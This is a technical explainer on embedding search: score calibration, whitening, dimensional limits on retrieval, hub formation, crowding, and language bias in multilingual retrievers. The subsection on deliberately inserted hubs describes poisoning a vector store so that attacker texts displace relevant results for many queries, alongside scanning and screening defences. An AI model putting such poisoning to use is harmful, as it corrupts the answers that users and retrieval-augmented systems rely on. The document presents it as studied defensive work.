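Fitting sets a and b to minimise the squared difference between g(s) and the human ratings; a stretches the narrow band of scores and b shifts it. The other two curves are more flexible, but none of the three reverses the order of two pairs. The stored vectors don't change, so the index doesn't need to be rebuilt.

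Tacheny then tested the curves on 1,379 new pairs. People had rated 24.5% of these pairs at 0.8 or higher. In the table, precision is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people had also rated at least 0.8.

| Model | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision before calibration | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
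| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Of the six models, e5-base ranked the text pairs best, but the scale of its scores was almost the worst. After calibration, a threshold of 0.8 meant nearly the same thing for every model. More flexible calibration curves gave similar results, but the S-shaped curve produced no scores as high as 0.9 on the test pairs, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject all of them.

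Calibrating scores with an increasing curve preserves their order, so it can't correct ranking errors. Any two of the six models disagreed about which of two text pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, and calibration can't resolve those disagreements. Calibrated scores also depend on the human ratings used to fit the curve. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated scores were too low. For all-mpnet on one of them, calibration raised the average error from 0.041 to about 0.11.

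A high similarity score also doesn't mean that a text answers the question, as the handbook showed. Tacheny likewise warns that a calibrated score isn't the probability that a stored answer is correct. A later section discusses whether any score threshold can detect a failed search.

Improving the order of texts by similarity requires weighting the embedding dimensions differently. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tried this on expressions of physical measurements by fitting a linear model that gives each dimension its own weight. Agreement with the correct order, where 100 is perfect, rose from 33.4 to 36.4 on average across all the embedding models tested, and from 35.7 to 48.1 for one E5 model. The embeddings evidently hold some information that cosine similarity doesn't capture well, but better weights recovered only part of the correct order.

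### Training choices can change the cosine

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a deeper problem in the simpler, linear models behind many recommender systems. Such a system uses the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector to predict how much the user will like the film.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we triple the first number in every film's vector and divide the first number in every user's vector by three, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (1, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

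The predictions give no reason to prefer one version over the other. Steck and colleagues show that under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so the cosine between two films is arbitrary. Under another objective, which penalises large numbers in the user and film vectors separately, the cosine is unique but depends on the penalty. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in neural networks.

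Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the arbitrariness disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. With a large and varied set of items, uneven rescaling would change some of the lengths, so this constraint rules it out. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because uneven rescaling has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues also recommend training directly on cosine similarity, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

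Most text embedding models are trained on cosine similarity, so they largely avoid this problem. Bouhsine argues that the scores of such models "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but Tacheny's results support this only for the order of the scores. The scale of the scores can be misleading even when the cosine is unique.

### Centring and whitening

Another remedy is to change the vectors. Centring subtracts the collection's average vector from every vector. In the handbook example with equal shares, this removes the shared component, and the cosines return to 0.96, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.28.

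Whitening goes further. After centring, it rotates the vectors so that the new dimensions are uncorrelated, then divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, give the formula

z = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

where x is the original vector, μ is the average, U is the rotation and Λ holds the variance of each new dimension. Every dimension then has a variance of 1, so the directions that used to dominate count no more than the rest.

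The division can change the order completely. Suppose the vectors are already centred and rotated, and the two dimensions have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1.

| | Before whitening | Cosine with query | After whitening | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 0.1) | – | (1, 1) | – |
| Text X | (2, −0.1) | 0.995 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Text Y | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 0.71 |

Whitening changes the top result from X to Y. This improves the search if the second dimension distinguishes topics and the first mostly reflects something like text length, but makes it worse if the second dimension is noise.

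Herman found that whitening BGE-large embeddings replaced an average of 62% of a query's ten nearest neighbours, or about six of the ten results. This figure counts every result that differed from those found with the original vectors, whether or not it was worse.

Jung and colleagues instead used human relevance judgments to test whitening. They whitened the embeddings of two BERT-based retrieval models, and the models then reordered documents from three collections. Ranking quality rose by 4.7% to 6.8% for ColBERT, which keeps a vector for each token, and its average cosine similarity fell from about 0.22 to between 0.01 and 0.02. For RepBERT, which keeps one vector per text, ranking quality rose by 8.5% to 23.3%, though these figures use the better of two whitening methods for each collection.

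The two findings are compatible because a new order can be closer to what people consider relevant. Herman thinks such gains come from correcting a mismatch between how a model was trained and how people use it. On this view, whitening is most likely to help a model whose original order was poor. A team with relevance judgments for its own collection can check whether whitening helps.

Whitening or centring can also help if it makes the vectors easier for an approximate index to search. Let p be the share of the original k neighbours that remain among the k nearest after the change, and s the share of the new k nearest that the index finds. Herman shows that

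recall of the original neighbours ≥ p + s − 1

If a change keeps 90% of the neighbours and the index finds 95% of the new ones, the search returns at least 85% of the originals. Whether this beats leaving the vectors alone depends on how much the index was missing before:

- For HNSW, the graph index from the previous section, whitening lowered recall in all 22 of Herman's tests, with a median loss of 0.21. Centring helped in eight and hurt in none.
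- Product quantization compresses vectors by cutting them into pieces and storing a short code for each piece. On BGE-large it found 57.5% of the original neighbours without whitening and at most 53.4% with it. Rotating the vectors first raised this to 81.7% and cost nothing, because a rotation leaves every cosine as it was.
- MUVERA, an index for models such as ColBERT, uses random planes to sort token vectors into buckets. For a crowded model called GTE-ModernColBERT, centring raised recall from 0.136 to 0.468.

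Geometry explains the MUVERA result. A random plane separates two perpendicular vectors half the time. Adding a shared component of 0.8 narrows the angle between them from 90 to 37 degrees, so the plane separates them only about a fifth of the time. Different tokens therefore land in the same bucket, and the index can't distinguish them. But centring lowered recall by 0.12 to 0.16 for ColBERTv2, whose vectors are less crowded, so applying it to every model would be a mistake.

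### Predicting recall from the embeddings

Since the shape of the embeddings affects what an index misses, Herman tried to predict recall before building the index. For HNSW and IVF, the partition index from the previous section, formulas based on summary statistics failed. Herman instead generated an artificial collection, or "twin", with similar statistics:

1. Sort the real embeddings into 64 clusters, and record each cluster's size, centre and spread.
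2. Draw random vectors from clusters with those properties.
3. Build the intended index on the artificial vectors and compare its results with exact search.

Across 17 embedding models and a collection of 25,657 documents, the predicted average recall was off by 0.039 for HNSW and 0.034 for IVF. With real instead of artificial queries, the errors fell to 0.011 for HNSW and 0.027 for IVF.

The clusters mattered most for predicting recall. On BGE-large embeddings, HNSW's actual recall was 0.73. A twin that matched only the overall average and spread of the vectors predicted 0.47, and adding the clusters raised the prediction to 0.82. Crowding around a shared direction (anisotropy) had little effect, lowering HNSW's average recall by at most 0.02 to 0.04. This doesn't rule out Zhang and Miller's suggestion that anisotropy makes recall uneven between queries, because Herman predicted only averages.

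The method also has trouble with large collections. When Herman tested four embedding models on a new collection of a million documents, the twin with real queries still predicted IVF's recall to within 0.027, but its error for HNSW was 0.204. The real collection had fine local structure that helped the graph search, and the twin's 64 smooth clusters lacked it. Extrapolating from smaller twins reduced the error to about 0.06. Correcting that forecast with one real measurement reduced the error to about 0.03, but this requires building the full index for at least one model.

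## Why are some relevant texts rarely or never retrieved?

A relevant text can be missing from the top k results for every question it answers, even when the search is exact and the embeddings are well spread. This is partly because vectors with a fixed number of dimensions can produce only a limited number of different result lists. In ordinary searches, this limit matters less than where the model places the query and which other texts are nearby.

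### Some result lists are impossible

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, describe a search task as a relevance matrix. Each row is a query, each column is a stored text, and an entry is 1 if the text is relevant to the query and 0 if it isn't. With four texts and two relevant texts per query, there are six possible rows:

| Query needs | A | B | C | D | Vectors of two numbers | Vectors of three numbers |
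|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | possible | possible |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | impossible | possible |
| A and D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | possible | possible |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | possible | possible |
| B and D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | impossible | possible |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | possible | possible |

Suppose four texts have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). A query in the direction (x, y) ranks them by the scores x, y, −x and −y. No query can return A and C as the top two, because both x and −x would have to be larger than both y and −y. This is impossible, since one of x and −x is at most 0 and one of y and −y is at least 0. The same is true of B and D.

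With two-dimensional embeddings, some pairs of texts can't be the top two results for any query. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the texts can be treated as points on a circle, and the two nearest to a query are always next to each other. Four texts form six pairs, of which four are adjacent, while 46 texts form 1,035 pairs, of which only 46 are adjacent. Moving the texts around changes which pairs are impossible to retrieve, but not how many.

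Adding a third number to each embedding makes it possible to retrieve any pair of the four texts. With A = (1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, −1), C = (−1, 1, −1) and D = (−1, −1, 1), the query (0, 1, 0) returns A and C because its cosine is 0.58 with them and −0.58 with B and D. The query (0, −1, 0) returns B and D, and queries in both directions along the other two axes return the remaining four pairs.

### How long do the vectors need to be?

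The answer depends on how far apart the scores have to be. In the current version of their paper, Weller and colleagues require every relevant text to outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ. They then count how many queries fit into the space. Two queries that need different sets of texts must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume in d dimensions is ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times that of a small ball. If there is a query for every set of k texts out of n, it follows that

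C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. For a million texts and γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2, vectors need at least 12 numbers for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The last figure is more than the 3,072 numbers in a Gemini Embedding 2 vector.

However, that last figure is misleading, because a gap of 0.2 is impossible for every set of 1,000 texts, however many dimensions the vectors have. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, calculate the largest gap that vectors of length 1 can give every set of k texts. In a large collection, this maximum approaches 1/√k, which falls below 0.2 once k passes 25 and is about 0.03 for k = 1,000.

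In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to come close to the largest possible gap. They argue that models with around 1,000 dimensions can search billions of items, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, n.

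The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper did not require a gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant texts. It used the sign rank of the relevance matrix, which is the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant text can have a positive score and every irrelevant one a negative score. But mathematicians had shown in 1985 that about 2k dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, where k is the number of texts relevant to each query. Four dimensions would therefore be enough if each query had two relevant texts.

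Such short vectors would be useless in practice because the scores would be almost identical. For 50,000 texts and k = 2, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for a construction of this kind, but computers usually store these numbers to about seven significant digits.

### LIMIT, an easy task that embeddings fail

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles listing things a person likes and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two profiles answer each question, and all the answers come from the same 46 profiles. They chose the number 46 because that many profiles form just over 1,000 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

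The table gives the percentage of relevant profiles that each method found. BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search, and GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for each token.

| Method | In the top 2 | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector per text) | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GritLM (one vector) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini, 2025 version (one vector) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
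| Qwen3 (one vector) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors) | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

With only the 46 relevant profiles in the store, the best single-vector model still found 54% of the answers in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles at once, answered every question correctly. BM25 does well because the questions repeat the profiles' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3.

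Vector length can't fully explain the failures, though Weller and colleagues attribute them largely to it and each model did score better with longer vectors. When Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the vectors freely, with no language model involved, 12 numbers per vector were enough to retrieve every pair of 46 texts. The models in the table had 3,072 or 4,096 numbers per vector. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that vector length alone can't account for the scores.

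The optimiser experiment is also a weak basis for forecasts. Weller and colleagues extended its trend from 45 dimensions to 4,096 and estimated that vectors of that length could retrieve any pair from a collection of up to 250 million texts, which is too few for web search. Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions when they minimised a different loss, so the trend partly reflects the training method.

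In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept a model's stored vectors fixed and used the right answers to search for a query vector that would rank the relevant texts above all others. They found one for every question in LIMIT. But with the query vectors that Qwen3-Embedding-4B actually produced, only 1.5% of the relevant texts appeared in the top two results.

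Training on 700 LIMIT questions raised this to just 6.8% on new questions, although the model learned the training questions perfectly. The same training took GTE-ModernColBERT from 52.5% to 99.8%, perhaps because it can match individual words in the question with words in the profile. (Its untrained score was also well above the 23.1% that Weller and colleagues had measured.)

A newer benchmark, ANDOR, is even harder for single-vector models. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that training barely improves single-vector models on it but substantially improves models that use many vectors per text. They also prove that representing some patterns of relevance requires exponentially large single vectors but only moderately large sets of vectors.

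### What the limit means for ordinary questions

The theorem covers a collection in which every possible set of k texts is the right answer to some query. Real users ask for a tiny fraction of these sets. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, a dataset with 325,000 documents and about 20 relevant documents per query. It has 3,357 queries but about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents. Weller and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem can't predict which kinds of query will fail. Someone whose search misses one handbook page therefore has little reason to blame the length of the vectors.

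Wikum and colleagues repeated their search for ideal query vectors on 19 datasets more ordinary than LIMIT. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B's stored vectors, the ideal queries found at least 95% of the relevant texts on 17 of the 20 datasets (LIMIT and the 19 others). The model's own query vectors, even after training, found more than half of the relevant texts on only three datasets. This test is strict because each list of results is only as long as the number of relevant texts, but the models also did worse than the ideal queries when the list had 100 places.

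The comparison makes the stored vectors look somewhat better than they are. If a question has one relevant text, that text's vector is an ideal query, since its cosine with itself is 1, the maximum. Almost any collection passes this test, and nothing guarantees that a model could work out the ideal vector from the question alone. The training sets were also small, with 53 to 135 questions for each category of BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task, which they describe as contrived, that a small network could answer perfectly. A learner that sees only averages over its training data would need exponentially many of those averages to find that network.

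A relevant text can rank too low because its embedding is somewhere no query could reach, or because the model embeds the question in the wrong place. The comparison shows that the second is usually the cause.

### Hubs and the texts that nobody finds

Some texts are also retrieved far more often than others. A hub is a stored vector that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries, while an anti-hub appears among those of almost none. Hubs and anti-hubs occur together because each search returns only k results, so a hub that takes one place pushes another text out.

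Some texts are never retrieved because there are fewer result slots than texts. *HypRAG* (2026) measured hubs, the passages that are retrieved unusually often, among 100,000 passages of MS MARCO with 6,980 queries and k = 10. These queries produced 69,800 result slots, so at least 30% of the passages were certain to be left out, and filling the slots at random would have left out about half. The worst result came from an experimental model that represented each passage by the vector of a single special token. It never retrieved 97.45% of the passages, and the remaining 2,550 or so filled all the slots, appearing 27 times each on average.

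*GICDM* (2026), a study of image embeddings, gives a clearer sign of hubs because every stored image also served as a query. Each query returned its five nearest images, so an image appeared in five lists on average. If the results had been random, fewer than 1% of the images would have appeared in no list. In the least affected case, 10% appeared in none, and the most often retrieved 1% appeared more than four times as often as average.

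*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that inequality in how often texts are retrieved increases with the number of dimensions, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Longer vectors make more result lists possible, but they can also produce stronger hubs, which are texts that appear in unusually many result lists.

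### Why the centre attracts queries

Suppose two unrelated texts each lie at a distance of 1 from the centre of the collection. In a high-dimensional space, their directions from the centre are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem they are about √2 (1.41) apart. A vector at the centre would be closer to each of them than they are to each other.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, work out when the centre is closer to a given text than any of the other stored texts are. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the collection's variances along its main directions, from largest to smallest. Two quantities describe how evenly the texts spread out:

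effective dimension = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

effective rank = (v₁ + v₂ + …) / v₁

For n texts in a single bell-shaped cloud, the centre wins with a probability of at least 1 − δ if, roughly,

effective dimension ≳ log(n/δ) and effective rank ≳ log(1/δ)

These simplified conditions leave out constants. For 100,000 texts spread evenly in all directions and a probability of 99%, the exact version gives about 460 dimensions.

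A larger collection makes the condition harder to meet, because some text is more likely to lie closer to the query than the centre does. Anisotropy, in the sense of a few dominant directions, also makes it harder, because it reduces both quantities. This is consistent with the previous section, where a bland text became a hub because of a shared component. The variances here measure spread around the centre, and a component that all texts share equally adds nothing to them.

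Li and colleagues tested the idea on three models' embeddings of Wikipedia passages. In small collections, the centre of the whole collection was usually closer to a passage than any other passage was, but it lost this advantage as collections grew towards 100,000 passages. Real collections contain many topics, each with its own centre. When the researchers divided the passages into groups of about 100, the centre of a passage's group was closer to it than any other passage was in more than 74% of cases, measured by cosine similarity, whatever the size of the collection. Results were similar for questions that weren't in the store.

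Li and colleagues also found almost no real texts near these centres, so natural hubs are just closer to a centre than most other texts. Conversely, a text far from every centre matches most queries poorly, even if it contains the only correct answer to one of them.

### How much does crowding matter?

A text can also disappear from the results because its neighbourhood fills up. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, derive a simple formula for this. They assume that each query has one right text at a distance ε and that the other texts are scattered at random, with an average density λ near the query. If V is the volume of the ball of radius ε around the query, the expected number of texts closer than the right one is λV, and

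P(right text comes first) ≈ exp(−λV)

If an average of 0.1 texts are closer to the query than the right one, the right text comes first 90% of the time. With an average of one closer text the chance is 37%, and with three it is 5%. In d dimensions, the volume V that contains these closer texts grows with ε^d, where ε is the distance from the query to the right text. A slightly better embedding can therefore help a lot. In ten dimensions, moving the right text 10% closer to the query cuts the average number of closer texts by about 65%.

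Ashrafi and Roth extend the argument to a shortlist of L texts for a reranker. The right text drops out when at least L others lie closer. If at least a share I of the texts on a popular topic lies closer than the right one, trouble starts at around

N = L / I

texts on that topic. For example, suppose the shortlist has 20 places and 0.1% of the popular texts lie closer, so N is 20,000. Under the same random model, the chance that the right text makes the shortlist is 99.7% with 10,000 popular texts, 47% with 20,000 and 2% with 30,000. Nothing about the right text or its query has changed.

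All of this is derived from the assumptions. Ashrafi and Roth matched the theory with data only in an artificial two-dimensional space. For real collections, they measured how often the first result was correct as they added similar items, using exact search:

- For 100 pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora, the first result was almost always right until there were about 25,000 other questions. With about 200,000, it was right less than 60% of the time.
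- For 50 plots of film noirs, fewer than 20% had another film noir as their nearest neighbour after about 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots had joined them.
- For 50 photographs of otters, the figure fell below 30% with about 12,000 photographs of similar mammals.

Only the first of these tests checks whether a search finds a particular text. The second result may reflect genre labels more than lost texts, since a film noir can reasonably have a crime film with a similar plot as its nearest neighbour. The decline in the Quora result also looks more gradual than the one in the theory's shortlist example. If the formula gives 60% at 200,000 questions, it gives 94% at 25,000. The measurements support the claim that crowding pushes texts out, but they don't establish a sharp threshold in real collections.

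Reranking was of limited help on a collection of newsgroup posts. A longer shortlist contained more of the right texts, but beyond 100 places the reranker's results stopped improving or got worse because it confused the right texts with the many similar ones. Ashrafi and Roth suggest filtering by a label such as genre before the search, which removes the similar texts but requires reliable labels and an index that supports filtering well.

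Searches can also begin to fail when a system keeps adjusting its embeddings in response to users. In a simulation where 98% of queries concerned mainstream crime films, searches for film noir worked well for about 1,500 steps and then failed almost completely within another 500. This result applies only to systems that retrain in this way.

### Hubs that someone inserts on purpose

Anyone who can add texts to a store can try to create a hub, a text that appears in the results for many unrelated queries and displaces relevant texts. In Li and colleagues' tests, inserted texts making up 1% of the collection reached the top ten for between 46% and 94% of queries, depending on the model and the dataset. The tests used exact search, so a more thorough index would not prevent this.

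One defence is to scan the index regularly for suspicious vectors. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which describes such a scanner, reports that typical hubs appear in the results for 20% to 50% or more of queries, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents. The normal rate depends heavily on the size of the collection. When each query returns 10 texts, the average text appears for 5% of queries in a store of 200 texts but for only 0.01% in a store of 100,000.

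An inserted hub can do damage until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, therefore screen each text before it enters the index. They record the score of the k-th result for each query in a test set. A new text that beats this score would enter that query's top k. The screening program holds the text for review if this happens for too large a share of the test queries.

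They tried this on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents with 5,571 test queries. They set the limit so that it would hold back about 1% of a separate sample of harmless documents, which came to roughly four test queries. The share of harmless texts held back varied enormously by type:

| Harmless texts | Held back |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 0.0% |
| Definitions and overviews from the collection | 1.1% |
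| Random documents from the collection | 1.2% |
| Natural hubs (the 1% of documents retrieved most often) | 86.2% |

At the main test setting, the screen caught every inserted hub when the attacker could choose the vector freely. When the attacker had to produce actual text, it caught an average of 91% over five runs and 79% in the worst run. The detection rate also depends on the embedding model. With e5-large, the screen caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at a single topic.

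The main drawback is that natural hubs get held back too. By the table's definition, they make up 1% of the collection, so they account for most of the 1.2% of random documents held back. Some may be retrieved often because they answer many questions. No search can find such a document until someone reviews and releases it. Pathak and Sharma propose checking where a document came from, since its score alone can't distinguish a natural hub from an inserted one.

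Pathak and Sharma found that screening each topic separately didn't help catch hubs that dominate one topic but look harmless overall. In their main comparison, per-topic screening caught no additional effective hubs with any of five embedding models, and with one model it held back 33% of the harmless definitions and overviews. It caught 85% of hubs made of actual text on average, fewer than the single overall limit did.

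Pathak and Sharma connect this to anisotropy. The average query vector for each topic points in a similar direction to the overall average (cosine 0.47 to 0.96), so a vector that ranks highly throughout one topic tends to rank highly in others too. The exception was COVID-19 research, a small, self-contained topic with only 50 queries. A hub there could escape both kinds of screening, and per-topic screening did worse than the overall limit because the harmless documents on that topic were already close together.

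## What goes wrong when queries and documents are in different languages?

A relevant text is more likely to rank too low when it is in a different language from the query. Multilingual embedding models place texts from dozens of languages, often around 100, in one space, so an English question should be close to an Arabic passage that answers it. Cross-language matching uses a query in one language to search documents that are all in another, such as an English question put to an Arabic archive. Mixed ranking ranks documents in several languages in one list. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Most of the failures occur in mixed ranking, which an organisation needs if it has files in both English and Arabic.

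### An Arabic-English test

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, built two collections from two United Arab Emirates government websites that publish every document in both Arabic and English. The legal collection covers 390 laws and has about 1.5 million words. The travel collection has about 150,000 words of advice on topics such as visas and embassies. The researchers kept only one version of each document, choosing its language at random, so the Arabic and English documents don't differ systematically in subject or difficulty. A program then generated about 1,600 legal and 2,000 travel questions, each answerable from a single document, and chose the language of each question at random.

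They tested two widely used open models, BGE-M3 and multilingual-E5-large. Each search returned 20 passages, and a language model checked whether any contained the answer. The table shows Hits@20, the share of searches in which at least one passage did.

| Question | Document | Legal, BGE-M3 | Legal, E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% | 93% | 90% |
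| English | English | 86% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% | 91% | 55% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% | 79% | 64% |

Multilingual-E5 did much worse whenever the question and document were in different languages. BGE-M3 had serious trouble only with English questions about Arabic documents, so a developer who tested it only with Arabic questions would have missed the problem.

The final answers were also less accurate when the languages differed. A reranker cut the 20 passages to five, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an answer from them. When question and law were in the same language, 67% to 70% of answers were correct. For English questions about Arabic laws, 30% were correct with BGE-M3 and 22% with multilingual-E5. When none of the 20 passages contained the answer, about 10% of answers to legal questions were correct, although the same model got 27% of all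 legal questions right without search. Part of that difference may be because searches fail more often on hard questions and because the prompt told the model to use only the passages.

To find the cause, Amiraz and colleagues repeated the searches but looked only at documents in the language that held the answer. For an English question about an Arabic law, they searched only Arabic passages. Hits@20 became nearly the same for all four combinations of question and document language. Both models could therefore match an English question to the right Arabic passage, and the errors came from comparing that passage's score with the scores of English passages. The restriction also removed about half of the competing passages, which makes any search slightly easier, but this alone is unlikely to close a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

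No real system can search this way, since it doesn't know in advance which language holds the answer.

### Language as part of the vector

An embedding reflects the language of a text as well as its meaning. Language acts like the shared component described earlier, except that only texts in the query's language share it. Suppose it makes up a share s of every vector's squared length, and the language parts of English and French are perpendicular. If r is the cosine between the meaning parts of a query and a text, the score is

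same language: (1 − s) × r + s
different language: (1 − s) × r

Suppose the text with the guest password in the office handbook from the first section exists only in French, the guest asks in English, and s is 0.2. The values of r are the same as before.

| Stored text | Language | Match in meaning (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Staff must change their Wi-Fi password every 90 days. | English | 0.96 | 0.968 |
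| B. Guests must sign in at reception. | English | 0.80 | 0.840 |
| D. Le mot de passe Wi-Fi des visiteurs est heron-42. | French | 0.97 | 0.776 |
| C. The canteen opens at noon. | English | 0.60 | 0.680 |

Text D is the best match in meaning but ranks third, behind a text about the front desk, so with k = 2 the guest never sees it. If the whole handbook were in French, no text would get the extra 0.2, and D would rank first. The same effect occurred in the restricted Arabic-English searches.

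A foreign text outranks one in the query's language only if its r is higher by more than s / (1 − s), which is 0.25 here. Since r can't exceed 1, no French text can outrank an English text with an r above 0.75, however well the French text answers the question.

The same thing happens in real collections. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran English queries on a collection that holds each passage in 14 languages. For one query, multilingual-E5-large ranked the right English passage first, which was a short text about what animals are. The next four results were English passages about protein in primates' diets, insect wings, wildlife photography and plants. All 13 translations of the right passage ranked below them.

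### How much do models differ?

In *MLAIRE*, the same team (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the pull towards the query's language in 33 publicly available retrieval models, using collections that contain the same passages in several languages. Their "language preference rate" is the share of queries for which the right passage scores higher in the query's language than in any other. The table shows some results for XQuAD, a collection in 12 languages, so picking a version at random would give a rate of about 8%. Ranking quality is nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant texts near the top of the list and has a maximum of 100. All 12 versions of the right passage count as relevant.

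| Model | Language preference rate | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-E5-large | 99.9% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 76.5% | 92.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4% | 88.1 |
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 51.5% | 94.9 |
| LaBSE | 24.0% | 64.7 |

Among the 33 models, those with a higher preference rate for the query's language tended to have lower ranking quality (a correlation of −0.40). LaBSE is low on both measures, so a low preference rate doesn't guarantee good ranking.

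A model can score well on a cross-lingual benchmark and still strongly favor documents in the query's language. *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compared five multilingual models. On a dataset of English queries with relevant documents in other languages, multilingual-E5 had the right document in its top 100 for 93.8% of queries. Yet it favored documents in the query's language almost as strongly as did BM25, a keyword method that can match little across languages. In a collection of at most about 26,000 documents, the right foreign document can reach the top 100 even if dozens of irrelevant English ones rank higher, but an agent that reads only the top five would then miss it. On a harder dataset that covered eight languages, multilingual-E5 found the right document for only 48.3% of queries. The best model in the comparison, Nomic Embed v2,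 found it for 82.6% and returned documents in different languages in nearly equal proportions.

An average over all relevant documents can hide the bias too. For English queries on a collection of European Parliament speeches, multilingual-E5-large found 30.2% of all relevant speeches in its top 20, but only 9.5% of the relevant speeches in languages other than English.

The difference between models may come from their training data. *MLAIRE* notes that multilingual-E5 was trained on queries paired with passages in the same language, while Qwen3-Embedding was also trained on pairs in which the query and passage are in different languages. If a training batch mixes languages and every right passage is in its query's language, any passage in another language must be wrong. A model can then lower its loss by treating language as a clue to relevance. This explanation is plausible but untested,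 because the models also differ in size, design and many other ways.

Some researchers describe the bias as a pull towards English. In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval Through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) combined English documents with documents in one other language. They report that most models ranked unrelated English documents above the relevant document in the query's own language. With multilingual-E5 on XQuAD, a user would have to read down to rank 651 on average to find both language versions of the right passage for Chinese queries, and to about rank 53 for English ones.

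For this model, though, the bias seems to favour the query's language rather than English. In the *MLAIRE* tests on the same dataset, multilingual-E5 scored the Chinese version above the English one for every Chinese query, so the version near rank 651 was almost certainly the English one. The direction of the bias varies between models, so developers need test queries for each pair of languages.

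### When is a preference for the user's language useful?

If a store has the same passage in several languages, most people want the one they can read. Language models also do better when the passage is in the language of the question. In *MLAIRE*, Jang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the right passage for each question, either in English or in the question's language. When the question was not in English, the model gave fewer correct answers with the English passage and replied in the wrong language more often.

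The preference does harm when an irrelevant text in the query's language ranks above a relevant text in another language. The preference rate doesn't measure this, so Jang and colleagues also classified the top result of each search. In a collection covering 122 languages, BM25 had a preference rate of 89.8%, and 43.7% of its top results were irrelevant texts in the query's language. The embedding model harrier-oss-v1-0.6b had a slightly lower preference rate, 81.7%, but only 22.4% of its top results were irrelevant texts in the query's language.

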